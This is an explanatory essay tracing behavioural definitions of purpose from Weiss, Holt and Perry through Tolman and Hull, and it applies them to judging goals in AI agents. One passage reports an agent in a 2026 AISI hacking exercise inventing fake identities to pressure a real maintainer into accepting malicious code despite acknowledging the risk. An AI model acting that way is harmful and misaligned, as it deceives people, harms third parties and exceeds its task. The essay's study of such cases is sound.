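# Purpose defined by behaviour, from Perry and Wiener to Dennett, and what it means for attributing goals to AI systems

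## What does it mean to read a purpose off behaviour?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it happens for the sake of some outcome. For example, a rat runs through a maze to get food, and a person searches their coat pockets to find the car keys. For more than a century, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have tried to distinguish such behaviour from other behaviour using only what an observer can see. Older authors called it "purposive" or "purposeful", and the usual name for the property today is goal-directedness.

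The American psychologist Albert Weiss illustrated the difficulty with raindrops in a 1925 passage that Hull (1937) quotes at length in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*. Weiss supposed that every raindrop somehow gets to the ocean, falling from leaf to leaf to the ground, then running into a rill and on by brook and river to the sea. One could say that the sea is the drop's purpose and that each fall from one leaf to the next is a means to it. But Weiss remarked that this only means virtually every drop gets there. He added that human behaviour is "merely a complication of the same factors".

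Hull took Weiss to be claiming that striving and rainfall both ultimately reduce to electrons and protons, not that enough splashing and evaporating adds up to a person looking for keys. He contrasted Weiss with the physicist Arthur Eddington, who denied that anyone could get from such materials to a rational and morally responsible human being. Hull complained that neither man had offered a theory from which the facts of behaviour followed. The complaint is fair, but Weiss could be right about the electrons without solving the puzzle. A rat and a drop of water both consist of electrons and protons, yet "it is after the food" tells us something about the rat that "it is after the sea" does not tell us about the drop.

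The raindrop can be compared with four other things. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than the dial setting and off when it is warmer. A hungry rat learns its way through a maze to a food box. A target-seeking torpedo, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made a standard example in their 1943 paper on purpose and feedback, steers towards a ship by following a signal from it. A language model agent is a program in which a language model receives a task in words and then chooses one step after another, running commands or opening web pages, until it stops. If Weiss's supposition holds, the raindrop reaches its end point more reliably than any of the other four, even though it is the least plausible candidate for having a goal. Reliably ending up somewhere therefore cannot be what makes that place a goal.

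Ten years before Weiss wrote, the Harvard philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt had found a better way to describe falling things. In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics*, Holt (1915) argued that a falling body is essentially moving towards the centre of the earth, not the floor it will strike, and that one could remove the floor without altering the pull. The same reasoning applies to a raindrop and the sea. Water runs downhill, and where the land slopes into a closed basin it runs into a salt lake instead. We can predict what the drop does equally well without mentioning the sea.

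If we delete the goal from our description of the rat, we lose a great deal of predictive power. If an experimenter floods a maze that a rat has mastered and drops the rat in at the entrance, it will swim to the food box. Its limbs now make quite different movements, so a list of the movements it had learned would not have predicted the swim, whereas "it goes to the food" would. The torpedo, likewise, turns when the ship turns. This is only a rough test, though, because water behind a dam rises until it spills over the lowest point of the rim, which looks much like getting round an obstacle. Authors have also never agreed on whether the thermostat has a purpose, like the rat, or lacks one, like the rain.

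### An end that comes after the act

A teleological explanation explains an event by the outcome it serves, as in "the rat turned left in order to reach the food". But the rat eats after it turns, and in physics since Galileo and Newton, causes do not come after their effects. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990) collects some responses to this problem. The philosopher Ernest Nagel reported that critics equate teleology with a belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization", and called that belief "a species of superstition". Bertrand Russell observed that "why did this happen?" can mean either "what purpose did this serve?" or "what earlier circumstances caused this?", and judged that only the second question had led to scientific knowledge.

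The problem is worse when the goal is never reached, as when the torpedo misses or someone has emptied the food box overnight. In those cases no future event could have caused the behaviour, although the behaviour up to that point may have been exactly the same as in a successful attempt.

Von Glasersfeld explains purposeful behaviour by past experience rather than future events. Someone who fishes for the toothpaste that fell behind the basin is guided by a memory or expectation of how to reach it, not by the future event of holding the tube. The cause therefore comes before the act, which removes the superstition that the future can cause the present. This explanation fits a thermostat less well, because a thermostat has no experience to draw on and follows a dial that a person set beforehand. It fits people best, and perhaps rats, but even there it explains observable behaviour by an expectation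 that others can't observe.

The American psychologist Edward Tolman (1922) asked how anyone could build a science on elements that are by definition "private and non-communicable". For example, when one person describes an inner experience of colours to another, the listener can learn only whether the two of them behave alike towards colours, naming them and pointing to them in the same way. The colours might "feel" quite different to each of them, and no description would reveal the difference. The same argument applies to intentions. Saying "I meant to do that" is another piece of behaviour, and the observer has to judge how much it counts as evidence.

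William MacDougall (1929), in *Fundamentals of Psychology*, thought that this line of reasoning left out too much. If you stick a pin into a thousand hands, he suggested, every hand jerks back, which looks like a law of nature. But a psychologist with a point to prove keeps the hand still and smiles. Someone who only records movements can do nothing with this fact, while someone willing to listen to the psychologist's account may learn a lot. MacDougall granted in passing that the account might be a lie. This concession matters because a listener then needs some other way to check what the psychologist was trying to do, and conduct is the obvious candidate.

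### What behaviourists did with the word

MacDougall's opponent was John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, a mainly American movement that made behaviour, not consciousness, the subject matter of psychology. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), Watson described psychology as an objective natural science that aims at "the prediction and control of behavior". He held that introspection, meaning people's reports on their own minds, was not essential to its methods, and he recognised no dividing line between humans and other animals.

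In his debate with Watson, MacDougall distinguished Watson's ban on introspection from his mechanism, the doctrine that every human action follows from earlier processes on mechanical principles. MacDougall argued that mechanism emptied "purpose", "intention" and "goal" of meaning, and he asked the lawyers in the room what use they would have for a judge who could not inquire into a murderer's intentions. It is doubtful that mechanism has this effect, since a torpedo is mechanical and engineers still talk about its target. But the distinction is useful, because behaviourists who all agreed to do without introspection disagreed about the word "purpose".

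Zing-Yang Kuo wanted to eliminate the concept of purpose. Mills (1998) recounts in *The Birth of Psychological Behaviorism* that Kuo thought the principles that explain a stone's behaviour should be enough to explain a human being's, and that believing in a drive which directs behaviour meant believing in a spiritual agency. Kuo also made a sharper argument about maze experiments. The experimenter decides beforehand that the food box is the end, and carries the rat back to the entrance once it has taken the food. The rat's movements end at the box because the experimenter stops them, so Kuo concluded that any purpose in the experiment "belongs to the experimenter".

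This is a good warning, because an observer who chooses when to stop watching can make almost anything look as though it had been heading for the place where the watching stopped. Weiss's raindrop seems to have the sea as its purpose only if we stop watching there. The water later evaporates and forms clouds again, so we might as well call the cloud its purpose and the sea a means. But Kuo's argument does not show that the rat has no goal of its own. An experimenter can move the food or block the usual path and see whether the rat adjusts its route, and deciding in advance where the trial stops does not determine the result.

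Tolman kept the word for roughly this reason. He had studied at Harvard under Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, and according to Mills he took his treatment of purpose directly from Perry, who had set out in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* to study it "as an objective phenomenon". Watson had defined responses as muscle contractions and gland secretions. Tolman objected that an account in those terms would be mere physiology. For him, the units of behaviour were acts such as sniffing, sitting or galloping, and the practical value of a behaviourism built on them would lie in what it could do with motive and purpose. In his later book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), the marks of purpose are persistence and docility, in the sense of teachability, which is a readiness to change what one does according to whether it brings about a given result. One reviewer thought it about time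 that psychologists could use such concepts "without trembling from fear of metaphysical bogeys". In *Edward Chace Tolman*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Ritchie (1964) credits Tolman with being the first to recognise that anyone who wants to understand animal behaviour must study purpose experimentally.

Hull's position was between Kuo's and Tolman's. He accepted that organisms strive for goals, but hoped to derive this striving from postulates about stimulus and response. He and Tolman both took purposive behaviour to be a real pattern, but disagreed about whether a description in smaller units could replace it.

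### Whether, which and how strongly

"Behaviour" here means what a system does to its surroundings and how that varies with what happens to it, leaving aside its internal structure. A film of a rat turning left records one movement, but the rat's behaviour also includes what it would have done if the food had been on the right. A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about.

People tend to ask three questions about goals together: whether a system has any goal, which goal it has, and how strongly it pursues it. With the raindrop, the doubt is whether it has a goal at all. There is less doubt that a rat heading for the food box has one, but it could be after the food, the shelter of the box, or just the corner where the box stands. A rat that gives up at the first blocked passage may have the same goal as one that tries every passage in the maze, but pursue it less strongly. Strength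 of pursuit also differs from success, since a torpedo with a sluggish rudder may steer towards its target as hard as it can and still miss.

Two terms from decision theory and machine learning make these questions more exact. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a numerical score.

A T-shaped maze has a lamp over each arm. On every trial one lamp comes on, left or right equally often, and the food is always in the lit arm. Rat A goes to the lit arm with probability 0.9 and to the dark arm otherwise. Rat B always goes left, whichever lamp is lit. The utility function gives 1 for finding food and 0 for an empty arm. A policy's score is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which here equals the chance of finding food.

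| Policy | Left lamp on | Right lamp on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat A (follows the lamp) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rat B (always left) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who watched only the trials with the left lamp on would conclude that rat B was keener than rat A. Over all trials, rat B does no better than chance. Rat A does much better, but its score leaves open whether it misses one time in ten because it does not care much or because it does not see well. The score also does not show that rat A is after the food. If the utility function instead gave 1 for standing under a lit lamp, with or without food, rat A would still score 0.9. As long as the food is always under the lit lamp, these trials cannot distinguish the two goals.

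Rat B gets a perfect score under a utility function that assigns 1 to ending up in the left arm, and so does the raindrop under one that assigns 1 to reaching the sea. A utility function that fits is therefore very easy to find, and finding one is not yet a reason to believe there is a goal.

Developers of AI systems now have to judge from behaviour whether a system is pursuing something that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave language model agents a hacking exercise, and one of them, without being told to deceive anyone, invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the deception to persistent pursuit of the assigned task. This implies that the agent had the expected goal but went to unexpected lengths to achieve it. A model's statements about itself are unreliable evidence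 of what it is pursuing. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, investigators who reviewed the case found that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and proceeded anyway. In September 2026 its developer, Anthropic, conceded about a separate set of incidents that it should not have made strong claims about its models' beliefs based solely on what they said they believed. By then the company had, among other checks, re-run the models from points partway through those incidents with edited evidence to see whether their actions changed.

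## Why did Perry deny that a thermostat is fully purposive?

A thermostat switches the heating on because the room is cold, and it would do so even if the heating had stopped warming the room. Perry made this point at the end of his 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, and it is why he ranked the thermostat above the raindrop but below an animal that can learn.

Perry started from ordinary speech. He provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. For instance, someone flicks a switch because they expect that to bring light. He then asked whether a simpler idea could pick out the same actions without mentioning expectation. One candidate was tendency, where a process heads towards some later state. The other was adaptation, where a living thing adjusts to its surroundings.

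### Heading towards a state

In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics*, Holt attacked what he called the "bead theory" of causation, on which each state of a falling body causes the next. He held that the law governing the fall is what explains it. Since a law covers the future as well as the past, physics might seem to show that purpose is simply causation read backwards in time.

Perry rejected this using the law v = gt, where v is a falling body's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second, every second) and t is the time since it began to fall. The speed depends on how long the body has already fallen, so a stone that has fallen for two seconds is moving at 19.6 metres per second whether it hits a ledge a moment later or falls for another minute. We can infer the stone's past from its speed, but only because we have already assumed that the past determined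 the speed.

People usually speak of a tendency when the later part of a process is remarkable. A rolling ball tends to come to rest, and cooling water tends to freeze. By the second law of thermodynamics, the energy of the universe tends to spread out as heat until none of it can do any work. Perry replied that these states stand out to us but play no special part in the process. A ball that is slowing down passes through every speed on its way to zero, and it doesn't slow for the sake of reaching zero any more than for the sake of reaching any speed just above it. The final spread of heat interests us because it would make life impossible. The second law would describe a purpose only if each exchange of energy happened at least partly because it was a step towards that state.

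A remarkable coincidence is not evidence of purpose either. Perry quoted the philosopher G. H. Palmer on the storm that arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed. We would not find the wreck among the causes of the storm or of the sailing, however closely we studied them. Perry granted that such an event might have a purposive explanation. But some coincidences are bound to be remarkable, so we would need a further fact about how the event came about as evidence of purpose.

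He also considered the idea that something is "for" a tendency if it helps the tendency along and "against" it if it hinders it. The slope of the land helps a river reach the sea in this sense, but nobody thinks the slope has the aim of getting it there. In all these cases, the event does not depend on what it leads to. Perry argued that we can say something happens "for the sake of" a result only if we find that it happens because it has that result and not some other.

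### Why a candle flame does not count

Adaptation looks more promising, because living things return to a particular state when something disturbs them, rather than just running down to a resting point. But a candle flame apparently does this too, since it stands up again after a gust of wind bends it.

Perry denied that the flame belongs in the same class. When the gust stops, the causes that gave the flame its shape carry on as before, and the flame has done nothing to oppose the wind. In a steady draught the flame stays bent, whereas a heated room can stay warm while the window is open.

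He therefore separated a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain equilibrium. A clock that is running down tends to equilibrium, but it would tend to maintain equilibrium only if it also had a mechanism that rewound the spring whenever it ran slack. Perry thought that such a self-winding clock does resemble an organism in this respect. He put the thermostat in the same class, along with the governor that corrects a steam engine's speed. It made no difference to him that people had designed these machines. He saw no reason why such mechanisms could not have arisen in nature, and he separated the question of how an inventor works from that of how the invention works.

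### Three kinds of adjustment

Perry's general name for what the thermostat does is complementary adjustment: the system's response and the action of the environment add up to a constant result. The simplest kind is compensatory adjustment, for which he wrote

O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

Here O₁ is the initial state of the organism, Eₐ is the effect of the environment and Oᵣ is the effect of the organism's response. The environment has to vary independently of the organism, or there would be nothing to adapt to. The organism also needs its own store of energy. The disturbance only releases this energy, so the response need not be proportional to the energy of the stimulus. In a thermostat, for example, the slight bending of a metal strip can turn on a furnace. Perry's biological examples include coughing, which clears a particle from the throat, and breathing faster when the muscles give off too much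 carbon dioxide.

A worked case shows how the formula applies. Suppose that a thermostat is set to 20 °C and that the heating is replacing exactly the heat that escapes through the walls. E is the number of degrees by which some event would shift the room's temperature over the next hour if the heating did not change. R is the shift that the change in heating produces. The heating has enough spare power to add 5 degrees. (The table puts the opposition between the two into the sign of R, where Perry's first formula has a minus sign.)

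| Event | E | R | E + R | Room after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window | −3 | +3 | 0 | 20 °C |
| Someone uses the oven | +2 | −2 | 0 | 20 °C |
| A freezing gale blows in | −8 | +5 | −3 | 17 °C |

In the first two rows, the response cancels the disturbance. In the third, it falls short because the heating is already running at full power. Perry allowed for this by calling a house adapted to an environment only if its heating can cope with the usual changes there.

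A growing organism does something slightly different, because it moves towards a state that it has never been in. Perry called this progressive adjustment and wrote it as a chain:

O₁ + E₁ + R₁ = O₂, O₂ + E₂ + R₂ = O₃, and so on up to Oₙ

Perry illustrated progressive adjustment with numbers, using Roman numerals for the environment and Arabic numerals for the organism: I + 1 = 2, III + 0 = 3, V − 1 = 4, II + 3 = 5, and so on up to 10. The environment's contributions (1, 3, 5, 2) come in no particular order, but the total rises by one each time because the organism adjusts its own contribution. At 10 the organism is mature and switches to compensatory adjustment. Eating when hungry is also progressive, since each mouthful brings the animal closer to being full.

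Preparatory adjustment looks most like foresight. A migratory bird starts flying south at the first autumn chill, well before the cold could harm it. Its first wingbeats do nothing to cancel that chill. It is the whole flight that offsets the whole winter, which Perry wrote as

(E₁ … Eₙ) − (R₁ … Rₙ) = 0

The bird leaves before the cold arrives, so the disturbance never reaches it. An animal that runs from a distant enemy does the same on a shorter timescale. A heating system with an outdoor sensor also does this, in a small way, when it starts up before the room has cooled.

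Perry nevertheless thought the bird only appeared to have foresight. He relied on the physiologist R. S. Lillie, who had pointed out that a small and often inconspicuous part of a situation triggers behaviour that suits the whole situation. On this account, the bird responds to the chill and would presumably still set off if no winter followed.

### Acting because of the result

All three kinds of adjustment fit one rule, E + R = C, where C is the constant result (or, in progressive adjustment, the next value in an orderly series). Perry's main argument is that, in a thermostat, E is the independent variable (what an experimenter would change) and R is the dependent variable (what changes as a result), while C stays constant. So the heating came on at three o'clock because the temperature dropped at three o'clock. The fact that the room always ends up at 20 °C describes the rule connecting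 the drop to the heating, but it cannot explain why the heating came on at three rather than four.

For an act to occur because of its result, the result has to be the independent variable. The act must occur when it would lead to a certain outcome, which Perry labelled M, and must not occur when it would not lead to M.

We can check this by changing what the act leads to. Suppose that an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner, so that its "on" signal cools the room. When the room drops to 19 °C, the thermostat switches on, and it stays on as the room drops to 18 °C and below, until someone intervenes. It keeps doing the same thing even though the result is now the opposite. The target-seeking torpedo has the same weakness if it steers by a fixed rule. If someone crosses its rudder cables, it will keep turning away from the ship. But a rat that used to find food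 on the left and now finds an empty box there will sooner or later stop going left.

A similar idea later appeared in the philosopher Larry Wright's formula for goals and functions, and in Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

Perry accepted that we could still use the language of purpose about heating. He wrote that it "would not be nonsense" to call the temperature on the dial good and an open window bad. But he cared about telling the principles apart, and he thought it more convenient to keep the stronger words for adjustment that can be modified. His denial is therefore partly a decision about vocabulary, though the difference that the air conditioner example shows would remain whatever words we used.

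### Docility

Perry ends the 1917 paper by promising an account of behaviour that does meet the requirement, and a footnote announces an article called "Docility and Purposiveness" for January 1918. Docility here means teachability. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman summarised Perry's analysis in order to disagree with it. His summary is second-hand, but he was a former student of Perry's and was working on the same problem.

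The example is an experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. The kitten clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for eight or ten minutes, until it happened to pull a wire loop or lift a latch and the door opened. Over repeated trials it gradually learned the movement that worked. According to Tolman, Perry called the situation teleological mainly because the successful act is selected and the others are rejected.

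Docility makes the result the independent variable without requiring the future to act on the past, because what an animal does now depends on what similar acts have led to before. At first Thorndike's cat tries all sorts of things. Pulling the loop opens the door and squeezing against the bars does not, so on later trials the cat pulls the loop more and squeezes less. If Thorndike had disconnected the loop and made the latch work instead, a teachable cat would eventually have switched to the latch.

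This doesn't explain why an open door should count as success. A cat that had just eaten might be happy to stay in the cage and sleep. Perry called the missing part the "governing propensity", a standing readiness such as hunger that keeps the animal trying and determines which results matter. In *Motor-Affective Psychology*, a chapter of his later book *Realms of Value*, he listed the term with "drive", "determining tendency" and several others for the same kind of thing. He argued there that trial and error makes no sense without it, because the animal would not try and nothing would distinguish a success from an error. A drive in this sense is a force as well as a piece of equipment. It has stored energy, it tends to take control of the whole organism, and the steps by which it reaches its goal can change.

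Anticipation connects the propensity to the particular act. An experienced cat pulls the loop while the door is still shut, so the open door cannot cause the pull. On Perry's definition, the cat pulls the loop because the result it expects fits what its hunger requires.

### Does Perry need expectation?

Perry's provisional definition of purpose explicitly includes expectation. But docility, the capacity to learn, might have been enough on its own, because an observer can see a cat learning but not what it expects.

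Docility alone does not seem to be enough. Perry called behaviour automatic when we can deduce the response from the stimulus by a fixed rule. A cat that has learned to pull the loop whenever it is hungry and shut in the cage fits that description quite well. Tolman compared a human being to a slot machine, with stimuli as the pennies and responses as the candy, and he could fit learning into the comparison only by imagining a new machine after each thing learned. Each of those machines could be as automatic as a thermostat. The results of past acts explain why one machine replaced another over a series of trials, but they do not show that the cat is now pulling the loop in order to get out.

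Some household thermostats now raise the same problem because they learn how long a house takes to warm up. If the room is still cold at seven in the morning, they start the heating earlier the next day, so each starting time depends on the results of earlier ones. If docility is enough for purpose, these thermostats are purposive in this one respect. If purpose also requires expectation, deciding whether they are purposive requires explaining what it would mean for a thermostat to expect a warm room.

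A language model agent that tries a different command after an error message is also teachable within its task. This is evidence of purpose under Perry's test, but it does not establish whether the agent expects anything.

Perry's 1921 paper, "A Behavioristic View of Purpose", bears on whether a behaviourist may talk about expectation. In passages reprinted in *The once and future behaviorism* (2014), a post on a psychology blog, he argued that an enlightened behaviourist keeps all the facts about consciousness and gives up only the theory that the mind consists of the sensations people find when they look inward. Perry compared this with psychology's earlier abandonment of the soul, which he thought had left psychologists with a better understanding of the facts that the word had stood for. Behaviourists could likewise give up the introspective theory of expectation and keep the facts, provided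 that someone could describe expectation as something an organism does.

Perry later attempted such a description himself in *The Object of Interest*, another chapter of *Realms of Value*. He argued that expecting is movement that an organism selects and organises with reference to a destination. A snapshot of an animal's nerves or feelings will not reveal what it expects, so we have to watch it long enough to see where it is going. Perry added that an expectation can be wrong, and that what happens next either confirms it or comes as a surprise.

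An observer can therefore look for signs of surprise. An ordinary thermostat behaves in the same way whether or not its heating works, so nothing that happens can surprise it. An animal that stops short at an empty food box and starts to search shows at least that the empty box affected its behaviour. But the thermostat that starts earlier after a cold morning has also changed its behaviour, and it would be odd to call it surprised. The observer also needs more than one piece of evidence. Perry admitted that we cannot simply inspect what someone has in mind, and that we identify it from words, gestures and consistent behaviour taken together.

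By then he was no longer relying on behaviour alone. In *Motor-Affective Psychology* he complained that behaviourists had ignored introspection without replacing it, and he treated "I feel angry" as no less reliable than "he acts angry". So his account of purpose needs expectation, which he only partly succeeded in describing in terms of observable behaviour.

### Fixed instincts

Perry deliberately denied purpose to fixed instincts. In his 1917 account, a bird's migration is more complicated than a coughing reflex but just as automatic. He thought natural selection could explain why such behaviour suits its circumstances so well, because where the same conditions keep returning, the mechanisms that last are those whose responses help the organism survive. The results of migrating therefore affect which mechanisms last over many generations, but the individual bird still flies because of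 the chill.

Tolman disagreed, and thought the situation of Thorndike's kitten was teleological even if the kitten never learned anything. Hunger makes a whole group of acts ready, and the kitten tries them in no obvious order until one leads to food and removes the hunger. Tolman counted persisting until the hunger is gone as a purpose, with the clawing and biting as the means. Docility became central to his later work, but in 1920 he did not require it for purpose.

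He also doubted that instincts are as fixed as people supposed. He quoted an observer's description of a male Brazilian bird building a nest in a zoo in 1915. The bird bit at the air, threw a stick out of the nest and brought others back, and at one point pulled out many twigs while tugging at a single tangled one. It still ended up with a neat nest. This does not look like a series of set responses to set stimuli, although Tolman believed that some stimulus sets off each movement.

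The thermostat also keeps its heating on until the cold that triggered it has gone. It still doesn't meet Tolman's standard, because he required the acts to vary and the thermostat has only one. Suppose a controller instead tried the heater, the shutters and the air vents in random order until the room reached 20 °C, and then forgot everything. It would have a purpose under Tolman's 1920 analysis but not under Perry's.

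In *The Object of Interest*, Perry later replied to this kind of view, though not to Tolman by name. He criticised theories that identify an animal's goal with the state in which its drive comes to rest. According to such theories, random movements continue until a lack is gone. That describes cause and effect, and it could be true of something that was not aiming at anything. Perry insisted that hunger is an interest in food, not in the end of hunger.

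That is a reasonable objection to the forgetful controller, but it is harder to apply to the bird, which handles twigs in ways that can make a nest and carries on after wrecking part of it. Perry's 1917 scheme has only two categories for such an animal, automatic and docile, and the bird fits neither well. In *Motor-Affective Psychology* he wrote that purpose arises gradually, and that there are probably undiscovered kinds of process in between.

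## How was purpose tested in the laboratory?

In 1920, Tolman required only persistence for behaviour to count as purposive, but by the time of his 1932 book he also required docility. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a dissertation, summarises the later view: an agent acts with purpose G if and only if it "persists until" G and is docile with respect to G.

Suppose the goal is food. An animal persists until food if, when its first response brings none, it tries others until one does. It is docile with respect to food if, over repeated trials, it comes to choose successful responses sooner. A rat that finds the food on its first attempt and never runs again has shown neither persistence nor docility. To apply the definition, an experimenter has to interfere, for instance by blocking an alley or moving the food, and watch what the rat does.

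The thermostat still fails these criteria because it has only one act. A torpedo that steers by a fixed rule varies its course until it hits the ship, but it learns nothing from a miss. The rat persists and learns. A reviewer of *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* cited experiments in which a Paramecium, a single-celled animal, apparently did both too. Readers who thought that purpose requires a mind could take this as a sign that the criteria were too broad.

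### MacDougall's objection

In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprints, Tolman wrote that Perry's ethics course had given him his main concepts, and that reading MacDougall's *Social Psychology* for the course had reinforced them. He took docility from Perry. MacDougall had his own list of the outward marks of purposive action, including persistence, variation of effort and improvement with practice. Perry and MacDougall agreed fairly closely on what to look for, but MacDougall thought purpose was a striving in the mind and the outward marks were only evidence of it.

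In his debate with Watson, MacDougall gave the example of a man who invites a friend to the theatre. She declines, saying she has a headache, and he wonders whether it was an excuse. MacDougall argued that no instrument could tell him, and that a consistent behaviourist could not even ask the question. During the First World War, MacDougall had faced the same question with thousands of soldiers who might have been faking their symptoms, and sometimes a death sentence depended on the answer.

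Tolman replied in papers of the 1920s, among them *Behaviorism and purpose* (1925). Smith (1983), in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism*, quotes Tolman's view that MacDougall "merely infers purpose from these aspects of behavior", whereas behaviourists "identify purpose with such aspects". On this view the rat's persistent, teachable search for food is its purpose, and an observer has nothing further to infer. Smith traces the idea to the neorealism of Perry and Holt, which held that we can perceive another creature's mind as directly as its body.

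This reply works better for purposes than for headaches. If the friend turns down every invitation from this man and goes to the theatre with somebody else the same evening, he has good evidence of what she was trying to do, but he still doesn't know whether her head hurt. Tolman could study purposes and leave feelings to MacDougall, provided that behaviour can show what someone is trying to do without showing what she feels.

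His reply also has trouble with a hungry rat that is sitting still while the experimenter prepares the maze. The rat presumably hasn't lost interest in food, but there is no searching to identify its purpose with. According to Smith, Tolman hinted at a different approach in his 1932 book and worked it out later in that decade. He came to treat purposes and expectations as "intervening variables", which a psychologist infers from what has happened to an animal and what it then does. Tolman in effect conceded MacDougall's point about inference, but not his point about the mind.

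### Learning that does not show

Tolman's most famous maze experiment grew out of a disagreement about reward. Thorndike had proposed in his "law of effect" that animals form habits because satisfying results strengthen them. Tolman objected that this made the reward irrelevant to what the animal was doing, as if someone shot pleasantness at it "as from a squirt gun" once it reached the goal box. He thought a rat in a maze learns the layout and then uses it to get what it wants. If he was right, a rat with no reason to reach the end could know the way without showing it.

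In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested hungry rats in a maze with fourteen T-junctions. Each rat ran once a day for 17 days, and the experimenters counted entries into blind alleys as errors. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day onwards.

The rats that found food in the maze every day made fewer and fewer errors. For ten days the third group did much worse, like the rats that never found food. But after its first meal in the maze, its errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the rats fed there daily. Carroll's teaching page on the experiment reports that the rats that never found food still averaged more than 15 errors a trial near the end. Some reprinted graphs show the counts multiplied by a constant, so the contrast between the groups is more trustworthy than that number.

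A rat could hardly have learned fourteen turns from one meal. It must have learned most of them earlier, which is why psychologists call the effect latent learning. Those who believed that all learning needs some reward replied that even the rats that never found food improved a little, perhaps because being lifted out of the maze was mildly rewarding. That may be enough to defend their principle, but it does less to explain why performance changed so suddenly when the food appeared.

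An error count does not separate what an animal knows from what it is after. An observer on the tenth day would have concluded that the third group was bad at mazes. The result also fits poorly with Tolman's early claim that mental characteristics are observable patterns, since the rats' knowledge of the maze was barely visible in their behaviour until the experimenters changed what was at the end.

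Tolman called what a rat learns a "sign-Gestalt", meaning a sign, the thing it signifies and the relation between them. For example, a rat may learn that a white alley leads to food and a black one does not. Smith stresses that many different routes or movements can connect the sign to the thing it signifies. The theory therefore allows a rat to take a different route to the same food, but it does not give a mechanism that would make the rat do so.

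### Hull's derivation of striving

Hull tried to supply the mechanism. His 1937 system starts from six postulates about stimuli and reactions, none of which mentions wanting or expecting anything, and it arrives at the result that "organisms will strive for goals". Three of the postulates do most of the work:

- If a reaction repeatedly coincides with a stimulus while a drive such as hunger is active, and a reward follows soon afterwards, the stimulus gains the power to trigger the reaction. The link is stronger the closer the reaction is to the reward.
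- A tendency to react weakens when no reward follows or when something blocks the reaction. Much of this weakening spreads to the animal's other tendencies.
- Every reaction produces an internal stimulus of its own.

Hull first used them to derive something like expectation. Most of eating, such as swallowing, requires food, but a smaller part, such as salivating, does not. A rat is hungry during its run as well as at the meal, so hunger becomes able to trigger eating, and with it salivation. On later runs the rat therefore salivates from the start. Salivating produces an internal stimulus, which is present as the rat makes each turn. Since food follows, this stimulus becomes linked to each turn and helps to trigger the same turns on future runs.

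In this way, a small part of eating that occurs before the meal helps to bring the meal about. Hull called it the fractional anticipatory goal reaction and believed it to be the physical basis "of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". His account ingeniously answers the old worry that an end cannot cause the acts that precede it, because the part of eating that helps cause those acts happens before the meal.

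To derive striving, Hull imagined an animal that has learned two routes to the same reward and finds the preferred one, route A, blocked. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a habit needs a strength of at least 3 to have any effect, and that each failure on route A weakens the habit of taking it by 2 and the habit of taking route B by 0.5. One rat has practised route B a good deal and another has barely practised it.

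| Failures on route A | Strength of A | Strength of B, well practised | Strength of B, barely practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 (rat takes route B) | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 2 (rat gives up) |

Hull derived two outcomes from his postulates. After two failures, the well-practised rat switches to route B and gets its food. The other rat tries route A once more, and by then both habits are too weak to make it try either route, so it gives up even though route B was open all along. Hull attached special importance to this second prediction because nobody had yet run the experiment, so it could test his postulates.

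Hull's derivation shows how a mechanism without foresight could find another way to the food, as the rat did. This weakens any argument that infers a special mental force from persistence. Hull pointed out that a machine which obeyed his postulates would have to show the same behaviour, and he and others had already built simple devices that imitated conditioning. He also insisted that adding consciousness to the postulates made no theorem easier to derive, and he invited anyone who disagreed to produce a system in which it did. He admitted that his theorems did not cover moral conduct.

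Hull also responded to the raindrop example. Water that falls into a hollow sloshes back and forth and gradually settles, a little like the way an animal's failed attempts die away. Hull held that the two cases are essentially alike only if both can be derived from the same postulates by the same reasoning. He thought people could argue about the resemblance forever without a theory of each.

But the striving Hull derived is narrower than the ordinary kind. The animal must already know both routes, and it strives only for states that have rewarded it before. Hull left the question of which states are rewarding to observation, so his theory does not explain why food matters to a rat. The ten days without food in the latent-learning experiment are also hard for his theory to explain, because his rule for forming associations requires a reward.

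Hull's proof has another problem. When one route is blocked, the rat switches because one habit has become weaker than the other, and it would switch in the same way without any anticipatory reaction. Hull needed that reaction mainly so that both routes would count as "directed" at the food under his own definition. If that is the reaction's only role, the food explains how the habits arose but has little to do with what the rat is doing now.

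Yet some animals seem to have a particular food in mind. Hull himself cited monkeys that the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh had trained to solve a problem for one kind of food. When Tinklepaugh secretly substituted another kind, which they would otherwise have eaten, they tended to refuse it. Hull explained this refusal as frustration of the anticipatory reaction. It shows that the monkeys had come to expect a specific reward. But because they refused the food after solving the problem, it doesn't show that the expectation had guided them in solving it.

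### When the food turns bad

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a better test in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also received a second kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then removed the lever and made one food aversive by following it with an injection that made the rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the others it was the free food. Finally, every rat got the lever back, but pressing it now produced no food.

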